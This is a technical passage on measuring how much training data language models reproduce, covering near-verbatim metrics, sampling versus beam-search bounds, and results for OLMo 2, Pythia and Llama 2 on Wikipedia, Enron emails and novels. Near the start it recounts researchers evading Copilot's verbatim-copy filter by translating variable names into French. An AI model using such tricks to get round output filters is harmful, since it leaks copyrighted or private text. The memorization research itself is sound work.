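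Ippolito and colleagues were mainly interested in filters that block exact copies. They built one that stopped a model from generating any exact run of a set length from its training data, but the model still produced near-copies with misspellings, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which stopped it from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot completed the function with French names.

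Small token distances capture the misspellings well but not the French code. A renamed variable adds at least one edit each time it appears, so such a copy can easily exceed a tolerance of five tokens. A total at ε = 5 measures the risk of slightly altered copies but gives little information about paraphrases or translations.

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri define *k/n-correction*. For a suffix of n tokens, k is the number of tokens that are not the model's top choice when it receives all the correct tokens before them. This measure is not a distance, though it may look like one. The greedy test succeeds exactly when k = 0.

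Chen and Shokri illustrate this with the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the first three words, a hypothetical model outputs nine zeros, so every digit is wrong. But k is only 2, because the model would rank the other seven digits first if someone corrected the first and the seventh. For the Pythia 12B passage, k is 1 although the greedy continuation is 8 edits away from the text. A low k means an attacker needs few corrections to recover the exact text, while a small Levenshtein distance means an output already resembles it.

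Chen and Shokri measured k for Pythia 6.9B on 7,000 passages from seven parts of The Pile, using the last ten tokens of each passage as the suffix. About 10.5% of the passages had k = 0, and nearly 19% had k = 1 or 2. More than 40% of the passages of GitHub code had k = 0. The average k fell as models grew larger.

They describe the remaining 89.5% as partially memorized, which is too strong. A good language model ranks many tokens of ordinary prose first without having seen the text, so getting five of ten tokens right isn't by itself evidence of memorization. Also, k doesn't measure how probable the tokens are. A passage with k = 1 can have a high p_z if the correct token was a close second, or a p_z of zero under top-40 decoding if it ranked below 40th.

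Chen and Shokri also counted a suffix as extracted only if all ten tokens were correct. Their attack compares the model's token probabilities with those of a much smaller model, and favours tokens that are unusually likely under the larger model. It recovered some suffixes with k = 1 or 2 that greedy decoding missed.

### What the distance and tolerance decide

A tolerance of 5 allows changes to 10% of a 50-token suffix, or to about 16% of the shorter *Gatsby* suffix. The early experiment by Lee and colleagues accepted edit distances of up to just under 20%. There is no natural cutoff, and raising the tolerance never lowers the total probability. Extraction rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same distance metric, tolerance and suffix length.

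Token distances depend on how each model divides text into tokens. One model might use a single token for a line break followed by spaces, while another might use several, so the same formatting change can count as a different number of edits. Measuring distance in characters would avoid this problem. Levenshtein distance works for characters too, but Hamming distance often doesn't, because it requires equal lengths and two continuations with the same number of tokens can have different numbers of characters.

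Both distances treat all tokens alike, whether they are commas or dates. Three greedy continuations that Hayes and colleagues generated with Pythia 12B from Wikipedia articles show what this means in practice:

| Subject of the article | Error in the greedy continuation | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| A Polish village | Puts it south-west of a neighbouring place instead of east | 2 |
| Yoshihiro Nikawadori | Gives the year of his Olympics as 1984 instead of 1988 | 5 |
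| A species of sea snail | Copies the text exactly, then starts a different section near the end | 6 |

With a tolerance of 5, the first two count as near matches even though they get a key fact wrong. The third doesn't count, even though it copies most of the suffix exactly and may well be the more serious copy for copyright purposes. An output with the wrong date might reveal no private information, or it might reveal all of it except the date.

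These three passages count as extractable at any tolerance, because sampling produces the exact text of each between 7.5% and 9.7% of the time. Their totals do depend on the tolerance. At ε = 5, the total for Nikawadori includes both outputs with the correct year and outputs with the wrong one, without showing how much each contributes.

Reporting the total at several tolerances shows how much it depends on the definition of a near match. For *Gatsby*, the step from 0.1431 to at least 0.4681 comes entirely from continuations with a single substituted token, so most of the increase can't depend on a generous definition. A passage whose total stayed near zero until ε = 5 would be weaker evidence of extraction, and a tester would need to read the continuations to see how they differ from the original.

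## Estimating the total by sampling and bounding it by beam search

The near-match set is too large to score every member, but a tester can estimate its total probability by generating many continuations from the same prefix and finding the fraction within the tolerance. Cooper and colleagues propose searching for the most probable continuations instead and adding up the exact probabilities of those that match. This sum never exceeds the true total, whereas a sampling estimate can be too high or too low. For a passage near the 0.001 cutoff, the search also takes far less computation.

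### Estimating the total by sampling

*Monte Carlo estimation* approximates the total by random sampling. The tester draws M continuations under the chosen decoding scheme, measures each one's distance from the target suffix, and divides the number of near matches by M. If 12 of 1,000 samples match, the estimate is 0.012. Each sample matches with probability p_z,ε, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the procedure equals the true total.

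The drawback of sampling is that small totals require many samples. The probability that none of M samples is a near-duplicate is (1 − p_z,ε)^M, as with the repeated attempts that Hayes and colleagues consider. For a total of 0.001, keeping this probability at 5% or less takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995 samples.

If the total is 0.001, a set of 3,000 samples will probably contain a match, but it gives a poor estimate of the total. The expected number of matches is three, and getting one or five wouldn't be unusual. Those counts would give estimates of 0.0003 and 0.0017, which are on opposite sides of the cutoff.

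A precise estimate takes many more. Each sample counts as 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), writing p for the total. The average of M samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). For the standard error to be at most a fraction η of the total itself, the tester needs:

M ≥ (1 − p) / (η² × p)

With p = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the required number of samples is 0.999 / (0.01 × 0.001) = 99,900, or about 100,000. These would contain about 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 10. Reducing the relative error to 1% would take about 10 million samples.

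| True total | Samples for a 95% chance of a match | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7155 | 3 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

The first row uses the lower bound for the *Gatsby* passage under Llama 1 13B. Sampling works well for a passage that the model reproduces that often. But most training passages have totals close to zero, and the tester doesn't know in advance which passages have higher totals.

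Cooper and colleagues tracked the estimate for a different *Gatsby* passage under Llama 2 7B, using top-k decoding with k = 40 and a Levenshtein tolerance of 5. They drew 10,000 samples in each of three runs. After the first ten samples of each run, 30 in all, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to more than 0.10, so the passage might never leak or might leak one time in ten. The estimate stabilized only after thousands of samples.

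The beam search gave a lower bound of about 0.01 for the same passage, using about as much computation as 20 samples. The bound was 89.4% of the average sampling estimate. Because the total probability is so small, even 30,000 samples leave a standard error of about 5%, so we can say only that the search found roughly nine-tenths of the total. This result comes from a single passage, and the share could be quite different for others.

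### Beam search with exact top-k probabilities

Beam search dates from Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis on speech recognition. It builds text one token at a time, as greedy decoding does, but keeps a *beam* of B partial continuations instead of one, where B is a fixed number called the beam width. Most users of beam search want a single good output, but Cooper and colleagues' method, *top-k constrained beam search* (k-CBS), collects many outputs along with their probabilities.

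With B = 20, k = 40 and a 50-token suffix, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the prefix. The beam holds one empty continuation, with probability 1.
2. For each partial continuation in the beam, take the 40 most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1.
3. Extend the partial continuation by each of the 40 tokens, and multiply its probability by the token's rescaled probability. This gives 40 candidates for the first token and 800 for each later one.
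4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates as the new beam and drop the rest. Run the model on the new beam and go back to step 2.
5. At the 50th token, skip the pruning and keep all 800 candidates.
6. Measure each candidate's distance from the target suffix, discard those farther away than ε, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The search also drops any candidate that generates the end-of-text marker before the 50th token, because it can't reach the full length.

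Steps 1 to 5 don't use the target suffix, so a tester can run the search once and apply several tolerances or distances, including distances measured in characters, to the same 800 continuations. Cooper and colleagues also describe variants that drop candidates during the search once they can no longer match. For these variants, the tester must choose the distance and tolerance before the search.

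The rescaling in step 2 makes the result valid for top-k decoding. An ordinary beam search scores tokens by the model's full distribution. It could make the sum too high by including continuations with a token outside the top 40, which top-k sampling would never generate. It would also underestimate the probability of every continuation that top-k sampling can generate, making the sum too low. For example, if the top 40 tokens hold 98% of the probability at every step, the full distribution gives a 50-token continuation only 0.98^50, or about 36%, of its probability under top-k.

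Cooper and colleagues wrote their own implementation of beam search. In the widely used Hugging Face library, turning on top-k during beam search randomizes the search, and there is no simple option to skip the last pruning.

Skipping it requires no extra computation from the model, which has already computed the probabilities of all 800 candidates. Cooper and colleagues found that the extra candidates add only a few extractable passages overall, but can greatly raise the total probability for an individual passage.

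### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two tokens, a and b, and the target suffix is aaa. With a Hamming tolerance of 1, the near-match set is aaa, aab, aba and baa. Set B = 2 and k = 2. Top-k decoding then allows both tokens at every position, so rescaling changes nothing. The model's next-token probabilities are:

| Text so far | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| (only the prefix) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
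| a | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| aa | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ab | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ba | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| bb | 0.5 | 0.5 |

There are only eight possible continuations, so it's easy to calculate the true total for comparison:

| Continuation | Probability | Hamming distance | Returned by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.264 | 0 | Yes |
| aab | 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.066 | 1 | Yes |
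| aba | 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.243 | 1 | No |
| abb | 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.027 | 2 | No |
| baa | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 1 | Yes |
| bab | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036 | 2 | Yes |
| bba | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 2 | No |
| bbb | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 3 | No |

The four near matches add up to 0.897.

The search starts with a (0.6) and b (0.4), which both fit in the beam. Extending them gives ba (0.36), aa (0.33), ab (0.27) and bb (0.04), and the search keeps only ba and aa. It extends these to baa, aaa, aab and bab, and returns all four. The first three are near matches, so the lower bound is 0.324 + 0.264 + 0.066 = 0.654.

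The missing 0.243 is entirely the probability of aba. This continuation is more probable than aab, which the search returned, but the search dropped it because its first two tokens were less probable than the prefixes it kept. Beam search can miss the most probable continuations because it discards prefixes before scoring the tokens that follow. If it had also pruned at the last step, it would have returned only baa and aaa, and the bound would have been 0.588.

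### Why the sum is never too high

Cooper and colleagues prove that the search never counts a continuation twice, gives one too much probability, or includes one outside the near-match set, so the sum cannot exceed the true total.

The search never returns the same token sequence twice. All the candidates at a given step have the same length, and any two differ in an earlier token if they extend different partial continuations, or in their last token if they extend the same one.

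Each continuation's probability is the product of its rescaled token probabilities, which is exactly the probability that top-k sampling would generate it. Pruning doesn't affect this probability, because the model computes each distribution from the continuation's own text, regardless of what else is in the beam.

Finally, step 6 removes everything outside the near-match set. What remains is a part of that set with exact probabilities, and the members that the search missed can't have negative probabilities. So:

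LB = Σ Pr(v | prefix), over all returned continuations v within the tolerance

LB ≤ p_z,ε

The proof doesn't depend on how good the search is. If the search returned 800 unlikely continuations with their exact probabilities, the sum of those probabilities would still be a valid lower bound, though probably too low to be useful.

The search also gives an upper bound. The rescaled next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so the extensions of a partial continuation have the same total probability as the partial continuation. In the example, ab has probability 0.27, and its extensions aba and abb have 0.243 + 0.027 = 0.27. The totals also match after any number of further tokens, so the tester knows the total probability of each dropped candidate's extensions without exploring them.

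Every full-length continuation is either among those returned or begins with exactly one partial continuation that the search dropped. The probability the search didn't cover is therefore 1 minus the sum over everything it returned, whether near match or not. In the worst case, all of the uncovered probability belongs to near matches:

UB = LB + (1 − probability of everything returned)

In the example, the four returned continuations have a total probability of 0.690, which leaves 0.310 uncovered. Adding this to the lower bound of 0.654 gives an upper bound of 0.964. The true total, 0.897, lies between the two bounds.

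The upper bound is usually close to 1 with real models. To prove that a total is below 0.001, the search would have to return continuations that hold more than 99.9% of the probability. For ordinary prose that the model hasn't memorized, the probability is spread over so many continuations that 800 of them hold almost none of it.

### What a high or low bound establishes

A passage is extractable under the stated decoding scheme, distance and tolerance if the lower bound on its total probability is at least τ_min. If the bound is below τ_min, the passage may still be extractable, because the total can be much larger than the bound. For example, a passage with a bound of 0 or 0.0004 might have a total of 0.0004 or 0.4.

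Since beam search gives only a lower bound on the total probability, a passage with a bound of 0.1 could have a higher total than one with a bound of 0.2. An extraction rate based on these bounds is also a minimum, because it leaves out any extractable passage for which the search found too little probability.

Sampling, unlike beam search, can provide evidence that a passage is safe from extraction. If a passage's total were 0.001 or more, 2,995 samples would contain a match at least 95% of the time, so finding no match in that many samples is fairly good evidence that the total is lower. Drawing that many samples for every passage in a large test would take too much compute, but it may be worthwhile for a few sensitive ones.

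### Why memorized text usually survives pruning

A lower bound of 0 is always valid, so the method is useful only if the search tends to find the near matches with high probability. Cooper and colleagues argue that it should, because a continuation with a high overall probability can contain few improbable tokens.

As with an exact suffix, a 50-token continuation needs an average token probability of about 0.87 to reach 0.001. If c of its tokens each have a probability of α or less, the whole continuation has a probability of at most α^c. For any continuation with a probability of at least 0.001, this means:

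c ≤ ln(0.001) / ln(α)

With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 9.97, so at most nine tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less. Each of the other 41 or more has over half the probability at its position, so it must be the model's top choice there. With α = 0.1, the same formula shows that at most three tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or less. At most one can rank 40th, since a token with that rank has a probability of at most 1/40 and two of them would bring the product down to about 0.0006 or less.

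A continuation like this follows the model's top choices at nearly every step, and beam search explores those choices. Beam search is known for returning near-copies of the same output, which is a nuisance in most applications but useful here.

Survival is likely by this argument but not guaranteed, because the argument doesn't limit how probable the other candidates are. However, the search never drops a candidate whose probability is above 1/(B + 1).

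Suppose the search dropped a candidate with probability above 1/(B + 1). It must then have kept B others that were at least as probable. Together, these B + 1 candidates would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible because candidates of the same length are mutually exclusive.

A partial continuation's probability never rises as it gets longer, so a continuation that ends above 1/(B + 1), where B is the beam width, was above it at every earlier step. With B = 20, beam search therefore returns every full-length continuation with a probability above 1/21, or about 0.048. Sampling would need about 60 draws to have a 95% chance of producing a particular continuation at that threshold.

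For the *Gatsby* passage under Llama 1 13B, the guarantee covers the four most probable continuations, which have a combined probability of 0.4114. The lower bound was 0.7155, so the other 0.3041 came from continuations that the search kept but wasn't guaranteed to keep. In the two-token example, the threshold is 1/3, so the search was guaranteed to keep ba (0.36). It also kept aa (0.33), which is just below the threshold, and dropped ab (0.27).

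### Where the search can fail

The guaranteed level of 0.048 is 48 times the usual cutoff of 0.001. According to Cooper and colleagues, most extractable passages have no single continuation that reaches the guaranteed level. The guarantee also applies to each continuation separately, not to their total. If a model gave 1,000 near matches a probability of 0.0009 each, the total would be 0.9, and the search could in principle miss all of them.

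The position of an improbable token also affects what the search finds. Suppose a target suffix begins with a surname that ranks 25th among the possible next tokens, with a probability of 0.01, and that the model then completes the text almost perfectly. The total is about 0.01, ten times the cutoff. But the search keeps only 20 of the 40 candidates for the first token, so it drops the surname and probably finds nothing. If the surname were the last token, the search would return it, because no candidates are pruned at the last step.

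The exact text provides a way to measure how often such failures happen, since teacher forcing gives p_z without any search. Cooper and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the OLMo 2 models, using a beam width of 20:

| Model | Passages with p_z ≥ 0.001 by teacher forcing | Of these, missed when the search looked for exact text |
|---|---|---|
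| OLMo 2 7B | 69 | 14 (20%) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 102 | 16 (16%) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 161 | 19 (12%) |

The missed passages had relatively low probabilities. Larger models often assign memorized text a higher probability, which helps explain why the share falls with model size. These percentages aren't the miss rates for near-verbatim extraction, because the search may have found enough near matches to pass the cutoff even where it dropped the exact text, and it may also have missed passages whose exact text has a probability of zero.

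### Adding the exact text back

A tester can fill this gap with one more forward pass. If the search didn't return the exact target suffix, adding its probability, p_z, to the sum should give a higher lower bound that is still valid. The target suffix is always in the near-match set, teacher forcing gives its exact probability, and nothing is counted twice because the search didn't return it. This step is an inference from the proof. Cooper and colleagues don't describe it, though they do suggest running both methods and combining the sets of passages that each one finds extractable.

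The tester has to check that condition first. In the example with two tokens, the search did return aaa. Adding its probability again would raise the sum from 0.654 to 0.918, above the true total of 0.897.

Rounding makes the computed probabilities slightly uncertain. Teacher forcing processes the whole passage at once, while the search proceeds token by token and reuses stored results, so the two methods can give slightly different probabilities for the same suffix. In a test on *Winnie the Pooh* with Llama 2 70B, the probability of one passage's exact text reached 0.001 in the search but not under teacher forcing. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so a bound that only just reaches the cutoff isn't quite certain.

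Cooper and colleagues describe a similar but more ambitious correction. When the search drops a partial continuation that already has ε Hamming errors, that continuation can still match only if it copies the rest of the target suffix. The tester can compute the probability of that completion by teacher forcing and add it to the sum. In the two-token example, ab has one error, so its only matching completion is aba, with a probability of 0.243. Adding this to 0.654 gives 0.897, the exact total. A real search drops up to 780 candidates at each step, so the correction could require many extra passes, and Cooper and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments.

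### What the search costs

Cooper and colleagues measure compute in *token evaluations*, the number of tokens the model processes. The search processes the 50-token prefix once, which also gives the distribution for the first new token. It then processes one token for each of the 20 partial continuations at each of the remaining 49 steps, for a total of 50 + 49 × 20 = 1,030 token evaluations. Drawing M samples takes 50 + 49 × M if the model processes the prefix only once for all of them, so the search requires the same compute as 20 samples.

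| Method | Token evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 | One continuation |
| Teacher forcing | 100 | The exact value of p_z |
| k-CBS, B = 20 | 1,030 | A lower bound from up to 800 continuations |
| 20 samples | 1,030 | A 2% chance of any match if the total is 0.001 |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | A 95% chance of a match if the total is 0.001 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | A relative error of about 10% if the total is 0.001 |

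Detecting a total of 0.001 by sampling thus takes about 143 times as much compute as the beam search, and estimating it to within 10% takes nearly 4,800 times as much. A total of 0.001 is the hardest case among extractable passages. For a total of 0.1, 900 samples give the same precision with 43 times the compute of the search. For the *Gatsby* passage with a total of at least 0.7155, 40 samples are enough, which takes about twice the compute. Sampling also gives an estimate with a known margin of error, while the search gives a lower bound that may be far below the true total.

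Running time depends on more than the number of token evaluations. Teacher forcing takes a single pass, whereas the search needs 49 sequential steps after the prefix. The search also has to hold 20 continuations in memory at once and rearrange its stored results whenever the beam changes. In practice, it therefore takes more than ten times as long as computing p_z, especially on small models. Sampling also has to generate tokens in sequence.

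A wider beam would find more near matches, but the computation required grows almost in proportion to B. Cooper and colleagues compared beam widths of 20, 30 and 40 on *Winnie the Pooh*, using a variant of the search that drops candidates once they can no longer match. With Llama 2 70B, doubling the width from 20 to 40 nearly doubled the running time and raised the number of extractable passages from 962 to 988, out of 6,152. With the 7B and 13B models, the same change added at most three. The average near-verbatim probability of the extractable passages changed by less than 5%.

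They conclude that a width of 20 is enough. Widening the beam from 20 to 40 makes little difference for this book, but that doesn't show how close either width gets to the true total. If the model spreads its probability over many thousands of variants, a beam of 40 will miss most of them too.

### Stopping early

Most passages in a test aren't extractable, and the search can often give up on them before the 50th token. A continuation's probability can only fall as it gets longer. If the best candidate in the beam has probability m, no continuation that the search eventually returns can have more than m. The search returns at most B × k of them, so their sum is at most B × k × m. Once this is below τ_min, the lower bound can't reach the cutoff. The stopping rule is therefore:

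m < τ_min / (B × k)

With the usual settings, this is 0.001 / 800, or 0.00000125. If the tokens of the best candidate each had a probability of 0.5, the search would stop after 20 tokens and use about 430 token evaluations instead of 1,030. Testers save less time when they process passages in batches, because each batch takes as long as its slowest passage.

A stricter stopping rule is possible, though Cooper and colleagues don't use one. The final continuations can't have more total probability than the beam they descend from, so the search could stop as soon as the probabilities in the beam add up to less than τ_min, without multiplying by k.

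After an early stop, the algorithm reports a lower bound of 0. This means only that the search wouldn't have found enough probability if it had continued. The passage may still be extractable, because candidates that the search had already dropped might account for the missing probability.

### Other decoding schemes

A bound for top-k decoding with k = 40 applies only to that scheme, because changing k or the temperature changes the total. The same kind of search works for other schemes as long as it uses their probabilities.

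Cooper and colleagues also define a version for nucleus sampling, called p-CBS. It extends each partial continuation with each token that nucleus sampling keeps, using the rescaled probabilities. The search then prunes as before, and the proof of the lower bound still applies.

The main difference is that the number of candidates varies. When one token has most of the probability, the nucleus may contain only that token, but when many tokens are about equally likely, it can contain much of the vocabulary. A tester can limit the computation by keeping only the best B candidates at each step, or keep every candidate and risk a very large search. Cooper and colleagues ran no experiments with p-CBS.

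## How much more extraction the total reveals in experiments

In their paper on near-duplicates, Cooper and colleagues ran the beam search on Wikipedia articles, office emails and novels, using open-weight models whose training data included these texts. They repeated each test on *matched non-training text*, which is text of the same kind from outside the training data.

| Training text | Models | Passages tested | Matched non-training text |
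|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | OLMo 2 (7B, 13B, 32B) | The first 100 tokens of 10,000 articles | 5,000 articles created in 2024 or later |
| Enron emails | Pythia (1B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B) | The first 100 tokens of 10,000 emails | 2,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset |
| *The Great Gatsby* and other novels | Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 100 tokens starting every 20 characters | Three chapters of *The People's Dictator*, a 2025 book |

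As described earlier, the experiments used 50-token prefixes and suffixes, top-k decoding with k = 40, a beam width of 20, a Levenshtein tolerance of 5 and a cutoff of 0.001. Since the search gives lower bounds, every near-verbatim rate below is a minimum.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none has had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The experiments don't cover computer code, books still in copyright or commercial systems. They also leave out Llama 3.1 70B, the model that produced a near-copy of *Harry Potter*.

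### Wikipedia articles

These are the results for OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the three OLMo models:

| Criterion | Training passages extracted (of 10,000) | Non-training passages extracted (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | 61 (0.61%) | 1 (0.02%) |
| Greedy, near | 162 (1.62%) | 3 (0.06%) |
| Probabilistic, exact (beam search) | 142 (1.42%) | 2 (0.04%) |
| Probabilistic, exact (teacher forcing) | 161 (1.61%) | 2 (0.04%) |
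| Probabilistic, near (beam search) | 257 (2.57%) | 5 (0.10%) |

The near-verbatim total finds more than four times as many extractable passages as the standard greedy test. Cooper and colleagues show what near matches add by comparing the near-verbatim rate, 2.57%, with the exact rate from the same search, 1.42%. This comparison implies a factor of about 1.8. But the search misses some exact copies. Teacher forcing gives the true exact rate of 1.61%, so near matches raise the rate by a factor of about 1.6.

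Accepting near matches in the greedy output achieves much of the increase with little compute. It raises the count from 61 to 162 passages, about as many as teacher forcing finds, though not necessarily the same ones. After the prefix is processed, greedy decoding takes about a twentieth of the compute of the beam search because it extends one continuation instead of 20.

Smaller models had lower rates. For OLMo 2 13B, the near-verbatim rate was 1.88%, the exact-text rate by teacher forcing was 1.02%, and the greedy rate was 0.33%. The gap in percentage points between the greedy and probabilistic rates grew with model size at every tolerance from 0 to 5.

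Cooper and colleagues traced all five non-training passages to older text, so they count them as real extraction of text that the model saw elsewhere rather than as false alarms. One passage came from an article, created in 2025, about a provincial board in the Philippines. Its description of how voters elect the board also appears on about 80 other pages, most of them from 2020. Another came from a list of Oscar submissions that uses the same introduction every year.

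The same thing probably happens among the training passages, because each is the opening of an article, which is often its most formulaic part. The paper doesn't report how many of the 257 are templates.

### *The Great Gatsby*

The novel gave 13,390 passages. For the books, Cooper and colleagues used the search variant that drops a candidate once it can no longer come within the tolerance.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
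|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | 0.47% | 0.79% | 7.24% |
| Probabilistic, exact (teacher forcing) | 1.21% | 2.46% | 20.91% |
| Probabilistic, near | 1.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Passages extractable with near matches | 240 | 535 | 4,324 |
| Of these, extractable only through near matches | 76 | 208 | 1,606 |

None of the 10,457 passages from *The People's Dictator* was extractable under any criterion, with any of the three models.

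Passages extractable only through near matches made up a fairly steady share of all extractable passages in this book: 32% at 7B, 39% at 13B and 37% at 70B. An exact test would therefore miss about a third of the extractable passages at each size. Cooper and colleagues point out that the number of passages extractable only through near matches grew 21-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the total number of extractable passages also grew 18-fold.

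Many of the newly extractable passages are well above the cutoff. For the 70B model, their average near-verbatim probability is 0.086, or about one output in 12, and the highest is 0.863. For 1,289 of the 1,606 passages, the exact text has a reported probability of zero.

Cooper and colleagues took the exact text's probability from the beam search, so a zero may mean that top-k sampling could never produce the exact text, or only that the search dropped it. With the 70B model, the search missed 86 passages whose exact text reached the cutoff under teacher forcing. Some or all of these may be among the 1,606, so as few as 1,520 may depend on near matches.

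The passages also overlap heavily. A 50-token suffix from this novel is about 200 characters long, and a new passage starts every 20 characters, so about ten suffixes cover each point in the text. The 4,324 extractable passages therefore come from far fewer separate memorized excerpts.

Near matches also increase the measured risk for passages that an exact test already finds. For 12.7% of all the passages in the book, the 70B model's near-verbatim probability exceeds the exact probability by at least 0.1. This is 39.2% of the extractable passages. (The main text of the paper gives 32.9%, but the counts fit the 39.2% in its appendix.)

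### The same passages in larger models

To test whether larger models memorize the same passages more strongly, and don't just memorize more passages, Cooper and colleagues looked only at the *Gatsby* passages that were extractable from all three Llama 2 models. The median near-verbatim probability of these passages rose from 0.037 at 7B to 0.693 at 70B. At the median, a user would get a near-verbatim copy in about one of every 27 attempts with the 7B model and more than two of every three with the 70B model.

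This comparison leaves out passages that a larger model no longer reproduces, and there may be many of these in other settings. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that 30.4% to 41.5% of its sequences were easier to extract with a smaller model or a shorter prefix, although larger models and longer prefixes extracted more on average. It also found that partial leakage was no easier than exact leakage under top-k and nucleus sampling. The two papers measure leakage differently, so this finding isn't directly comparable with the *Gatsby* results, though it appears to conflict with them.

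Near matches in a small model can also help predict which passages a larger one will reproduce exactly. Of the 76 passages that Llama 2 7B produced only as near matches, 31 (41%) were extractable exactly from the 13B model, compared with about 2.4% of all passages in the book. Of the 208 passages that the 13B model produced only as near matches, 106 (51%) were extractable exactly from the 70B model, compared with about 20% of all passages. A developer could use near matches to find risky passages before training a larger model, though the evidence comes from one book and one family of models.

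### What the edits look like

Most of the differences are in spacing, punctuation, hyphens and spelling. Cooper and colleagues give several examples from Llama 2 70B:

| Book | Difference in the most probable near match | Exact probability | Near-verbatim probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | "when" instead of the misprint "whe" | 0 | 0.863 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | No stray space after a dash | 0 | 0.822 |
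| *Winnie the Pooh* | "honeycomb" instead of "honey-comb" | 0 | 0.643 |
| *Orlando* | Different punctuation in a quotation | 0.0007 | 0.408 |

In the first example, the copy of the novel used for testing has the misprint "whe". The model generates Fitzgerald's sentence correctly, but the exact test counts this as a failure because it doesn't match the misprinted copy. About ten overlapping suffixes contain the misprint, so one missing letter could account for about ten of the newly extractable passages.

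Such cases show a flaw in exact matching more than imperfect memorization by the model. Misprints are common in scanned or converted books, so a tester who requires exact matches would get a lower extraction rate from a worse copy of the same book.

### Other novels

Extraction varied widely between books. With Llama 2 70B, *Winnie the Pooh* had a near-verbatim rate of 15.6% and an exact rate of 10.9%. For Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, the rates were just over 0.4% and 0.31%. Both *Orlando* examples that Cooper and colleagues print quote older writers, Joseph Addison and Jonathan Swift, so even these low rates partly reflect text that Woolf didn't write.

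They also tested a newer and much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 34,271 passages from *Pride and Prejudice*. The exact text was extractable for 5,643 passages (16.5%). Allowing one substituted token raised the count to 7,132 (20.8%). For a tolerance of 5, the paper gives a count of 13,565, which would be 39.6% of the passages. The wording is unclear about whether this count includes all the extractable passages or only the new ones, but the first reading matches how the paper reports the other two counts.

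On that reading, most of the passages added by near matches in *Pride and Prejudice* need a tolerance above 1, while most of the near-verbatim probability in *Gatsby* comes from continuations within two edits. The result for *Pride and Prejudice* therefore depends more on the chosen tolerance than the result for *Gatsby*. Its control is also weaker, because the paper lists near-match tests on *The People's Dictator* for Llama 2 but only exact tests for Llama 3.1 8B.

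### Enron emails

The Enron emails come closest to personal data, because people wrote them to colleagues and friends without expecting them to be published. They became public during the investigation of Enron's collapse, and The Pile contains several copies of the collection.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | 0.74% | 1.81% | 2.86% | 3.84% |
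| Probabilistic, exact (beam search) | 1.54% | 3.21% | 4.83% | 6.10% |
| Probabilistic, exact (teacher forcing) | 1.92% | 3.53% | 5.16% | 6.52% |

Counting near matches raises the rate for Pythia 12B to 7.80%, or 780 of the 10,000 emails. Cooper and colleagues plot the near-verbatim rates for the smaller models but don't give the exact figures. For Pythia 1B, they report that about 55% of the extractable emails passed the exact test in the search, which implies a near-verbatim rate of about 2.8%.

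Near matches matter less for the emails than for *Gatsby*. For Pythia 12B, replacing the greedy test with exact probabilities raises the extraction rate from 3.84% to 6.52%, and accepting near matches adds another 1.3 percentage points. The share of extractable emails that the search found only through near matches falls from about 45% for the 1B model to 22% for the 12B model.

For each model, the search missed 32 to 44 emails whose exact text reached the cutoff under teacher forcing. For Pythia 12B, it found 170 emails only through near matches, and up to 44 of these may also be extractable exactly.

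The total still changes the estimated risk for many emails that the exact test finds. Cooper and colleagues describe a cluster of emails, present at all four model sizes, whose exact text has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. Including near matches typically makes the total two to ten times as high, well above 0.1. If an email's exact probability is 0.03 and its total is 0.2, a user would need about 33 attempts on average to get an exact copy but only five to get a near one.

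Near matches add at least 0.01 to the extraction probability for 69.7% of the emails extractable from Pythia 12B, and at least 0.1 for 28.6%. For Pythia 1B, the figures are 78.6% and 31.8%. The smaller model leaks far fewer emails, but near matches add about as much to the probability of extracting each one.

The greedy test also improves when it accepts near matches. For each Pythia model, the gap between the greedy and probabilistic rates narrows as the tolerance increases. Single greedy outputs could therefore be enough for someone who only needs a rough count of leaked emails.

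None of the 2,000 non-training emails was extractable by either method at any tolerance. Hayes and colleagues had used the same source for their control. Cooper and colleagues noticed that many of its emails contained news articles, which the model had probably seen elsewhere, and removed those emails.

These rates don't show how much personal information leaks. The test covers only the first 100 tokens of each email and treats a forwarded notice the same as a private message. Cooper and colleagues don't report how many of the extracted emails contain names, phone numbers or other personal details.

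### Verbatim share

To describe how much of a passage's risk comes from exact copies, Cooper and colleagues define the *verbatim share*:

verbatim share = 100% × p_z / (estimated near-verbatim probability)

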